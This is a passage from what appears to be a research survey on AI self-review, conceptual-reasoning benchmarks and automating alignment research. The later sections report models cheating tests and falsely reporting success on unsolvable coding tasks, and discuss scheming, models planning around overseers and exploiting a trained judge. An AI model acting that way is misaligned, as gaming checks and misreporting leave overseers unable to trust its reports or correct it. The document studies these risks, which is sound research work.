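SCoRe provides the clearest evidence that training can raise the accuracy above which self-review stops helping. On MATH, it raised this break-even accuracy from 24% to 86%, mostly by reducing the harm rate. But review would slightly lower the accuracy of a later model that started at 90% with the same harm and recovery rates, so those rates have to keep improving as first answers do.

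Rubric Curriculum RL improved the model's first drafts instead. The judge stayed frozen, and Motwani and colleagues did not test whether the trained model had become better at reviewing or revising its work.

SCoRe's gains carried over to a closely related task. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and tested it on HumanEval, another such set. After training, review raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% before training. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as the SCoRe model did, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

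The models trained in mathematics and writing also improved on new problems and prompts, but mostly ones similar to those they had trained on. Chen and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics, and Shao and colleagues only on proofs. The HealthBench gains came from a separate training run with medical criteria, so they show that Rubric Curriculum RL can be used in another field, not that practice at fiction improves medical advice.

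*To Mix or To Merge* reports the broadest transfer. After training on tool use, the model was more accurate at judging its own work when given the full working. This held in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, none of which were part of that stage of training. The average score rose from 83.3% to 91.1%. This may be because using tools requires a model to check the result of each step before taking the next. The experiment used one small model, so it is unclear whether larger models would benefit in the same way.

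Training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy on science questions from 42.7% to 58.5%, but its accuracy at judging its answers from the full working fell from 73.4% to 56.2%, slightly worse than if it had approved every answer.

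## Building evaluations where there is no answer key

Suppose a user asks a model to review an essay on free will. If the model reports that the essay uses "free" in different senses in its second and fourth paragraphs, the user can read both paragraphs and decide whether that is right. A report of no flaws is harder to check because it doesn't point to any passage. Someone would have to review the whole essay again, and finding nothing the second time still wouldn't prove that the essay has no flaws.

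How far a clean verdict can be trusted depends on the reviewer's record on work with known flaws, and on how common flaws are in the work under review. Suppose 50 of 100 essays are seriously flawed, and a reviewer reports a serious flaw in 80% of those and in 10% of the sound ones. It passes 10 flawed essays and 45 sound ones, so 18% of its clean verdicts are wrong. If 90 of the essays are flawed, the same reviewer passes 18 flawed essays and 9 sound ones, so two-thirds of its clean verdicts are wrong.

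Researchers can measure these rates with an answer key for mathematics problems and with planted errors for other work, though models catch planted errors more often than their own. For conceptual questions, researchers have tried asking experts to rate individual arguments, testing whether a model contradicts itself, and holding contests in which models criticize one another's answers.

### Rating the objection instead of the conclusion

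In 2025, Cooper and colleagues introduced LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of rated arguments. Each entry contains a position and a critique of it. One or more experts rate the critique, but not the position.

The experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
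| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength are meant to be multiplied. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either one would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Disproving X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the reader's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5. The product is about 0.17, so the critique refutes about a sixth of the position.

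Experts often cannot say whether a critique is central but weak or strong but peripheral, so the researchers compare only the product of centrality and strength. They start the overall score from this product, then raise it for insight or lower it for errors and poor writing. A complete refutation surrounded by confused and mistaken text might get 0.5.

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", a step that many philosophers consider impossible:

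1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises merely describe the world. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who thinks Bertie has no such duty can still accept it. Another critique locates the moral claim in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The same experts gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

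Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. Both critiques are clear, accept that the argument is valid and attack its central claim, so a reader has to consider the content of each premise to tell them apart. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Adding rated examples to the prompt prevented some failures of this kind.

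### Two ways to score a judge

Cooper and colleagues compared models' ratings with the experts' in two ways. One uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model reverses the expert's order, its loss is the difference between the expert's two overall scores. A tie gives half that loss, and the right order gives none. Preferring the failed Aunt Dahlia critique to the successful one therefore gives a loss of 1 by the main rater's scores, while reversing two critiques that an expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02.

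The researchers average the loss over each position's pairs, then over positions. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, had a loss of 0.080. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.158, only slightly better than the 0.173 from random ratings.

The other method compares the scores themselves. The loss for one critique is a weighted sum of the absolute differences between the model's scores and the expert's:

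0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

When the expert scores clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other scores mean little for a critique that nobody can follow. On the failed Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's loss against the main rater is 0.45 for the overall score, 0.18 for the product and 0.1 for correctness. The total of 0.73 is about three times the model's average of 0.242.

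Methods that compare scores directly can reward a model for predicting the score of a typical critique. On mean squared error, a simpler measure, only a few leading models beat a baseline that gives every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. The ranking method avoids this problem, but it cannot use the many positions that have only one critique.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models or settings, with and without extended reasoning. The ranking loss was lower with reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. No difference exceeded 0.015, which is less than the margin of error. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The finding is from 2025 and may no longer hold. The researchers ran every model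 at maximum effort in later tests, so those results don't show whether it does.

### How far the experts agree

Two experts, Emery Cooper (the main rater) and Caspar Oesterheld, scored the same 209 critiques. Measured against Cooper's ratings, Oesterheld's had an average weighted loss of 0.139 and GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208, so GPT-5 differed from Cooper about one and a half times as much as Oesterheld did.

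In a closer test, four experts independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements and were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument. Each expert's ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169. The average included each expert's own final ratings, which makes the experts look somewhat better in this comparison.

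Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text, but a few came from different intuitions. For example, some people believe that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. One critique is that, on this view, someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk but someone born without legs is not, which is odd. Four experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.35 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

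The experts also agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This supports the idea behind the dataset, that people can agree on how strong an argument is without agreeing on the question. But this isn't possible for every critique. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critique simply denies that God exists, an expert has to take a side to rate the critique.

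### One main rater and recognisable styles

The September 2025 paper describes a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the later 1,461. The average number of ratings per argument stayed at about 1.5. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model agrees with one careful researcher, whose colleagues usually agree with her. All the raters named in the paper either built the dataset or helped check it. Ratings from philosophers with different training and views would show how much of the agreement comes from a shared outlook.

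A model might also score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Models wrote 478 of the original 951 critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could use such differences to do well "in meaningless ways". The raters could not see the source of a critique, but they could often guess it, so style might have influenced their scores too.

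One control would be to give a judge the critiques without the positions. This judge could not check whether a critique attacked an important part of the position, so any agreement with the experts would have to come from style or general plausibility. If it scored almost as well as a judge that saw both texts, the benchmark would be a weak test of reasoning.

The way the researchers collected critiques may also exaggerate progress. They used their best model judges to select some of the model-written critiques, including ones that the judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly. These critiques are hard for those judges to assess, but not necessarily for later models.

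### Testing whether a model contradicts itself

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) needs no ratings. Suppose one instance of a model gives a 30% probability that an AI system will be conscious by 2050, and another instance gives a 35% probability that this will happen and that most philosophers will accept it. Two claims together can't be more likely than one of them alone, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. A program can detect this conflict without any theory of consciousness.

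A pair of probability estimates, one for A and one for "A and B", passes the test if P(A) ≥ P(A and B). ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about preferences. Models generated the constraints, and automated checks filtered them. The researchers then checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the benchmark score.

A model can pass tests like this with uninformative answers. If it answered 50% every time, it would never break the rule about A and B, and its probabilities for A and not-A would always add up to 100%. Asking about three mutually exclusive possibilities would reveal the problem, because its answers would add up to 150%. But no consistency test would detect answers that are detailed and consistent but false.

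Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how closely consistency tracks accuracy by using questions with known answers. One kind of question gives reports from news sources, along with each source's record. In separate sessions, a model estimates the probability that a claim is true, the probability that a source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful or careless. These estimates should satisfy the law of total probability:

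P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless)

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the source being careful, and a probability to the claim of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. Together, these imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, for the claim. If the model answers 60% when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which here gives 0.86. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

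In all seven models that Potash tested, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Some of this relationship is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

Consistent answers were still often wrong. Where the gap was at most 0.1, the average error ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 across models, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error was unavoidable because many items described the evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right, though a contradiction is still a good reason to distrust one.

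A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to change. In Gemini 3.8 Flash's most inconsistent cases, the figure calculated from its separate estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. But for Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers were better on average.

Asking a model again reduces contradictions only if they come from chance. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency, but many of Gemini's gaps persisted under every wording. Models that reasoned for longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

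These items have calculable answers, so Potash can't show that consistency tracks accuracy equally well on philosophical questions.

### Decision theory and the combined index

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers a part of philosophy in which some questions have right answers. Its problems resemble Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that is the strongest evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the choice that causes the best outcome.

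If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and one who takes everything can expect $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking everything, because the player's choice can no longer affect what is in the box. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they agree on what each one recommends here.

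The research organisation Epoch AI reports that DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take only the closed box. Only the 407 are scored, and guessing gets 40% of them right. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risk and used DTBench and LMCA, among other tests, to check for side effects. Their DTBench measure was a model's agreement with each decision theory, which shows changes in attitude but not in ability.

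The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three benchmarks, weighting LMCA at 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench at 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Its makers hope that measuring conceptual reasoning will help developers improve it. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) opposes that goal.

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score used in the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The score does not reflect whether a model is generally harsh or lenient. It also differs from the two losses in the 2025 paper, so the older and newer results are not directly comparable.

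| Benchmark | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | about 85 | Best models well below the ceiling |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | Best models well below the ceiling |
| DTBench | 20% | about 100 | Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly |
| Index | | about 91 | Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 (± 2.1) |

The ceiling for LMCA is 85 rather than 100 because experts' ratings contain noise that even an ideal judge could not predict. A model that scored well above 85 would probably have learned the main rater's habits. The index's ceiling is the weighted average of the other three ceilings: 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

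These scores are from 10 August 2026, before newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later. The best models already score close to the maximum on DTBench, so it can no longer distinguish much between them. General ability doesn't fully determine the ranking. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but scored lower than Opus 5 on the index, even with Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused.

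### Accepting an answer until an objection succeeds

Experts can still rate a short critique in a few minutes. If models start to write proofs that no expert has time to check, researchers will need another approach. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as correct until someone upholds a specific objection to it. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may be able to check whether a counterexample refutes the lemma on page 12.

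In their procedure, called critique-resilient benchmarking, models write the questions as well as the answers:

1. Model A writes a question and answers it. Every other model can attack both the question and the answer, and a single successful objection removes the question from the test.
2. Model B answers the question. If it fails to give an answer, A wins.
3. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or makes a specific objection and gives evidence for it.
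4. After an optional debate, models that are not involved in the dispute vote on the objection. A unanimous vote is final. If they disagree, people decide whether that one objection holds.

A wins if its objection shows that the answer contains an error or leaves out so much that nobody could check it in reasonable time. If the objection shows that the question was ambiguous or contradictory, neither side wins and the question is dropped.

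A statistical model then turns the results into rankings. If b is B's strength at answering, a is A's strength at setting questions and finding faults, and d is the extra difficulty of this particular question, then:

probability that B wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a − d))

With b = 1.5 and a = 0.5, B wins 73% of the time when d = 0 and 50% of the time on a harder question (d = 1). Nobody has to label a question's difficulty in advance, because it can be estimated from how often models fail.

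Marro and colleagues tried the procedure on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable when they resampled the data, agreed well with benchmarks designed by people, and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. These results are better evidence for the rankings than for any particular answer. If the procedure accepts about the same share of wrong answers from every model, the order can be right even though many of the accepted answers are wrong.

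The procedure suits fields in which a wrong answer contains a fault that someone can confirm on its own. Marro and colleagues note that subjective questions often lack this property. In LMCA, for example, one position is that approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like, lets people vote honestly without strategy. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically. Four experts scored this critique between 0.96 and 1 for correctness, but only between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, because other arguments also support the position. A yes-or-no ruling would count this correct but limited objection as either a refutation or a failure.

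### When an answer and its verifier share a mistake

When one of eight models writes a question and its answer, the other seven can critique them. If each critic had an independent 40% chance of finding a certain error in the answer, all seven would miss it only 2.8% of the time. But if all seven misinterpret a definition in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, they will all miss the error, and the question will enter the test with a wrong answer.

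A model that then gave the right answer could lose, because A would object that the answer was wrong, the judges would agree unanimously, and the dispute would never reach a person. Marro and colleagues assume that a verifier never upholds an invalid objection, but judges who share a misunderstanding would uphold one. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If people overturned 6 out of 200, about 3% of such verdicts would be wrong.

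Shared mistakes can do more damage in training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes training specialised versions of a large model in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. In each area, a verifier scores the outcome of the model's attempts, and training favours the behaviour that succeeds. If a verifier in such a system makes the same mistake as the model, training will reinforce the mistake while the score rises, so the mistake will be hard to notice.

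A useful check would not fail for the same reason as the answer. Running a program, consulting an original document or showing a person only the disputed claim could each expose a mistake that the answer and the model's critique share. Fewer such checks exist for conceptual questions, so it matters more that the experts do not all have the same background.

### Adding a test of self-critique

LMCA scores a model's judgement of arguments it is given, ACCoRD tests whether the model's separate answers agree with each other, and DTBench tests its first answers. None tests how well a model reviews and revises its own work. A model could rank other people's critiques well and still approve its own weak ones, or make a good one worse by revising it.

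LMCA already contains much of what a test of self-critique would need. Cooper and colleagues can also measure how well a model writes arguments. One model writes a new critique of a position from the dataset, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of the same position. They describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate, though the index does not yet include them. Researchers could extend this procedure as follows:

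1. The model writes a critique of a position, and the researchers save it.
2. In a fresh session, the model scores the critique with the rubric and then either keeps or revises it.
3. As a comparison, the model uses the same number of tokens to write new critiques from scratch and selects the best.
4. Experts rate all the versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

Under the rubric, a critique with an overall score of 0.5 poses a significant problem for the position, so 0.5 could be the threshold for success. Suppose 60 of 200 first drafts succeed. If the review turns 21 of the 140 failures into successes and 6 of the 60 successes into failures, the recovery rate is 15%, the harm rate is 10%, and the share of successful critiques rises from 30% to 37.5%.

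Some critiques would cross the line only because ratings vary. To measure how often this happens, the experts could rate some unchanged critiques twice without being told, and the researchers could count how many crossed in each direction. The researchers could also use the scores from step 2 to check whether the model is too generous to itself, by comparing its ratings with the experts' for its own critiques and for equally good ones by other models.

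Such a test would be expensive but feasible. Rating a short critique takes an expert about 5 to 15 minutes. If two experts each rated three versions of the critique for each of 200 positions, at 10 minutes per rating, the work would take 200 hours. A model from another family could do most of the rating if experts checked a sample.

One way to test self-critique is to show a model two of its answers that conflict and ask it to resolve the conflict. The model could do this by changing the better answer to fit the worse one. Potash's questions suit this test better than ACCoRD because their known answers would show whether the revision improved accuracy.

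Adding a review to DTBench would be simplest because each question has a correct answer, but it would reveal little about the strongest models. A model that answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly has only about eight errors to repair, and a harm rate just above 2% would cancel out the benefit of repairing them all.

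## Using the results to choose which abilities to improve

A model that already answers 98% of questions correctly gains far more from spoiling fewer right answers than from correcting more wrong ones, while the reverse is true for a weak model. A developer with limited time can use the measured rates of spoiled and corrected answers to estimate which improvement would help more, then run further tests to find out what is limiting the model.

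### What one point of harm or recovery is worth

With initial accuracy A, recovery rate R and harm rate H, a review changes accuracy by (1 − A)R − AH. Lowering the harm rate by one percentage point therefore adds A points of accuracy, and raising the recovery rate by one point adds 1 − A. At 90% initial accuracy, these gains are 0.9 and 0.1 points, so lowering the harm rate by one point adds as much accuracy as raising the recovery rate by nine. At 30%, they are 0.3 and 0.7 points, so raising the recovery rate by one point adds more than twice as much accuracy as lowering the harm rate by one.

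Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% accuracy on BoolQ, with a harm rate of 5.4% and a recovery rate of 35.0%. Halving the harm rate would add 2.4 points of accuracy. To get the same gain from recovery, the model would have to raise its recovery rate to about 58%. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 17.4% on GSM8K, where raising the recovery rate by four points would add as much accuracy as eliminating harm.

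A prompt that makes a model look harder for errors usually raises both the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it repairs) and the harm rate (the share of correct answers it spoils). If the model's initial answers are 90% accurate, the recovery rate has to rise by more than nine points for every point the harm rate rises, or the prompt won't improve accuracy. If spoiling an answer does three times as much damage as repairing one does good, the recovery rate has to rise by more than 27 points for the prompt to be worth using.

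The developer could instead improve the first answers. Accuracy after review is R + A(1 − H − R), so each extra point of initial accuracy adds 1 − H − R points. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, that is about 0.6 points, because the review would have repaired some of those errors anyway and will spoil some of the new right answers. Lowering H by one point would add 0.9 points. These figures assume that H and R stay the same as the first answers improve, and the formula leaves out the cost of each improvement.

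### Matching the failure to the remedy

A low recovery rate can have several causes. For example, the model may approve errors that it could easily fix, or it may lack a fact it needs. These problems require different improvements, and the tests described earlier can help tell them apart.

| Test result | Likely failure | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves wrong answers but fixes them once someone points to the fault | Missed errors | Training in detection |
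| The model can't fix a wrong claim even when someone points to it, and doesn't recognise the right one | Missing knowledge | Search, or training data that covers the facts |
| The model flags many right answers and then changes them | False alarms | A better rule for accepting revisions |
| Nobody can reliably tell whether a revision is better | No usable check | Expert ratings or experiments |

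Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its review repairs 60 wrong answers and spoils 35 correct ones. Of the 240 original errors that remain, the model can fix 120 when shown where the fault is, and another 90 depend on facts it lacks. Training it to find the fault in a third of the 120 would repair 40 more answers. Search that supplies the missing facts for half of the 90 would repair 45. A stricter rule for accepting revisions that blocks 20 of the spoiled answers but loses 5 repairs would gain only 15. It needs no training, though, so the developer might still start with it.

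The wrong remedy can waste a lot of computation. In the tests of share prices and basketball scores, more reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could state, so a longer review is a poor remedy for missing knowledge. Training on planted errors may not help much when a model misses its own errors, because small models trained that way still overlooked most of their own errors on Sudoku. Training on the model's own mistakes is likely to work better.

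An acceptance rule could require the reviewer to point to a specific fault, or it could keep the original answer unless a judge who doesn't know which version is which prefers the revision. Such a rule matters most for accurate models, because making even a few of their correct answers wrong cancels the gains from fixing the incorrect ones.

Some research groups have measured a failure and then designed a remedy for it in this way. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained to imitate corrections often made no edits, so they designed SCoRe to reward improvement between attempts. DeepSeek's researchers found that their proof generator claimed success too readily, so they rewarded it for admitting flaws. The table as a whole is an inference from how reviews fail. To test it, developers would have to compare remedies chosen this way with remedies chosen without the diagnosis, using the same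 resources for both.

### Why effort drifts towards checkable tasks

If nobody can tell whether a revision is better, a developer can't calculate a harm rate or reward a model for a good repair. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the "verifier's law" and lists five properties that help:

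- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so a system can try huge numbers of arrangements and keep improving the best one. An essay on free will lacks most of these properties. Experts disagree about what makes such an essay good, and reading one carefully takes much longer than a few seconds.

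Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so success on them can't show how much harder it would be to train models on hard-to-verify tasks. A more convincing reason to believe the law is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a fast, accurate score lets a model learn from many more attempts.

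Research on self-play, in which models learn from tasks and feedback they generate themselves, is also concentrated in verifiable domains such as mathematics and code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), documents this imbalance and attributes it to the verifier's law. The survey shows where researchers have chosen to work, which is only indirect evidence about where progress is possible.

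People can also make a task easier to check by doing the hard work once, before any model attempts it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases make a program almost as easy to check. Expert ratings of arguments also help in philosophy, but less, because someone still has to judge each new argument.

Rubrics offer another partial check. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. A rubric raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 36%, which is worse than guessing, to 75%, and the other eight models improved too. But even with a rubric, the best judge was wrong in about one in six comparisons, and a model in training could learn to exploit those errors.

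### The case for improving conceptual reasoning early

The drift matters most if the neglected tasks are important. Cooper and colleagues argue that they are, because much of the work that would reduce the risks of advanced AI can't be settled by a quick experiment or proof. This work includes deciding how to govern AI systems and how to align them, which means getting them to pursue the goals people intend. Once models can do this work as well as experts, they could produce far more of it than people do unaided. It therefore matters a lot how early models reach that point relative to when they gain abilities that create serious risks. The researchers suggest selectively improving the skills that reduce risk.

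The argument depends on which abilities arrive first. Suppose models will become good at safety research in 22 months and dangerous in 24, which leaves two months to use them. If targeted work brings the useful ability forward by four months, there are six months to use it. If the same work also brings the danger forward by one month, five remain. The work fails to add time only if it brings the danger forward by at least as much as the useful ability.

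Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why some of this work is harder to hand to AI. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a single number goes up. In ordinary science, they can test ideas with experiments or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and much thinking about the future, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in this last group because physicists could test its predictions.

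Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether those people do better after hearing two models debate the argument. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. In each case, the researchers know the answer, so they can measure whether the method of evaluation works.

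Researchers could study training in a similar way. If a model trained on easy problems also does well on harder ones that people can still mark, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard to mark. All of this is a research plan, and Carlsmith acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in philosophy than in fields with known answers. The planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they are for models reviewing their own work.

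### Safety assessments that nobody can check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, are less optimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without intending to deceive anyone. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Identifying a bus in a picture has no precise criteria either, but people do it reliably, so they can supervise a model that does it.

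One such task is inferring from a safety test how a model will behave in the real world. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Another task is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten may depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, so together they may be weaker evidence than they seem.

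An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the ten results together lower the chance to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption, they may count as only one result, which would lower the chance only to 33%. A model that reviewed its own assessment would probably accept the assumption again, so its approval would add little evidence.

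Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find, because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Some current failures are more obvious. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

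In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

These arguments support work on hard-to-check tasks, but they also cast doubt on using expert ratings for it. If experts share a blind spot, a model trained on their ratings will learn it. The experts in the study by Cooper and colleagues agreed closely about how good the arguments they rated were, but their agreement doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

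### Whether general progress will do the work anyway

In the 2025 tests, newer and larger models were usually better at judging arguments, and scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily since late 2024. If this continues, targeted work might only produce the same ability a few months earlier.

Commercial pressure could also help. Carlsmith notes that companies want AI to design products and plan business strategies, which also require good evaluation when results can't be checked quickly. But he warns that solutions could arrive too late for safety research. Mistakes are also less serious outside safety research, since a company can usually repeat a failed training run.

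*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that targeted work can help. Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, was trained on experts' ratings from LMCA, the index's main benchmark. It read each critique and gave a rating without writing out any reasoning. Across five ways of splitting the data, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

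Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below. Qwen gave 29% of them a score of at least 0.9 before training, and none of them after. The trained model also kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so it had not just memorised their phrasing.

Longer training helped further. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve passes through a smaller set of 262 critiques. This suggests that ordinary training had left a lot of ability unused. But the expert ratings used for training and testing came from the same project, so the model may have partly learned the preferences of the project's main rater. The experiment also didn't test whether the model wrote better arguments or found more flaws in its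 own.

### Better reasoning for harmful purposes

A model that is better at finding weak points in arguments may also be better at finding them in safety systems. If it has hidden goals, it could use the same skill to plan around its overseers. Critics add that AI research also requires judgement on questions with no known answer, so better conceptual reasoning could speed up AI development and leave less time for other safety work. They also doubt that a lack of skill is the main obstacle to using models for safety research, since people would still need to trust a model before relying on its work.

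Supporters reply that companies already invest heavily in coding and AI research, so a small dataset of philosophical arguments is unlikely to speed those up much. They prefer working on datasets to developing new general training methods, because other developers could easily apply those methods to riskier skills. They also argue that if a smaller model could reason well enough to help with safety, companies could use it instead of a more powerful model that might be harder to control.

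The strength of these replies depends on how far the training carries over to other abilities. Researchers could measure this by testing a model on LMCA, arguments, AI research tasks and deception before and after the training. A large gain on arguments with little change elsewhere would support selective improvement, while similar gains everywhere would support the critics.

Restricting access gives some protection. According to Epoch AI, LMCA is not public, and researchers have to request it from Redwood Research, the organisation behind it. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* offered an early version to "mission-aligned projects" in November 2025. This limits who can train on the data, but not how people use the resulting models.

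### When a benchmark becomes a training target

Restricted access also helps keep the test questions out of ordinary training data. A benchmark becomes less informative once developers train on it, because a model can raise its score by learning the raters' habits or the style of good examples. The reworded critiques in the judge experiment reduce the concern about style, but a superficial cue, such as a bold but empty claim, can survive rewording.

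The danger grows if developers use the trained judge to reward another model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes this as a next step and predicts that the second model will try to exploit the judge. To check for this, developers could keep some positions out of training and have new experts rate the second model's arguments about them. If the judge's scores rose but the experts' ratings didn't, the training would be raising the scores without improving the arguments.

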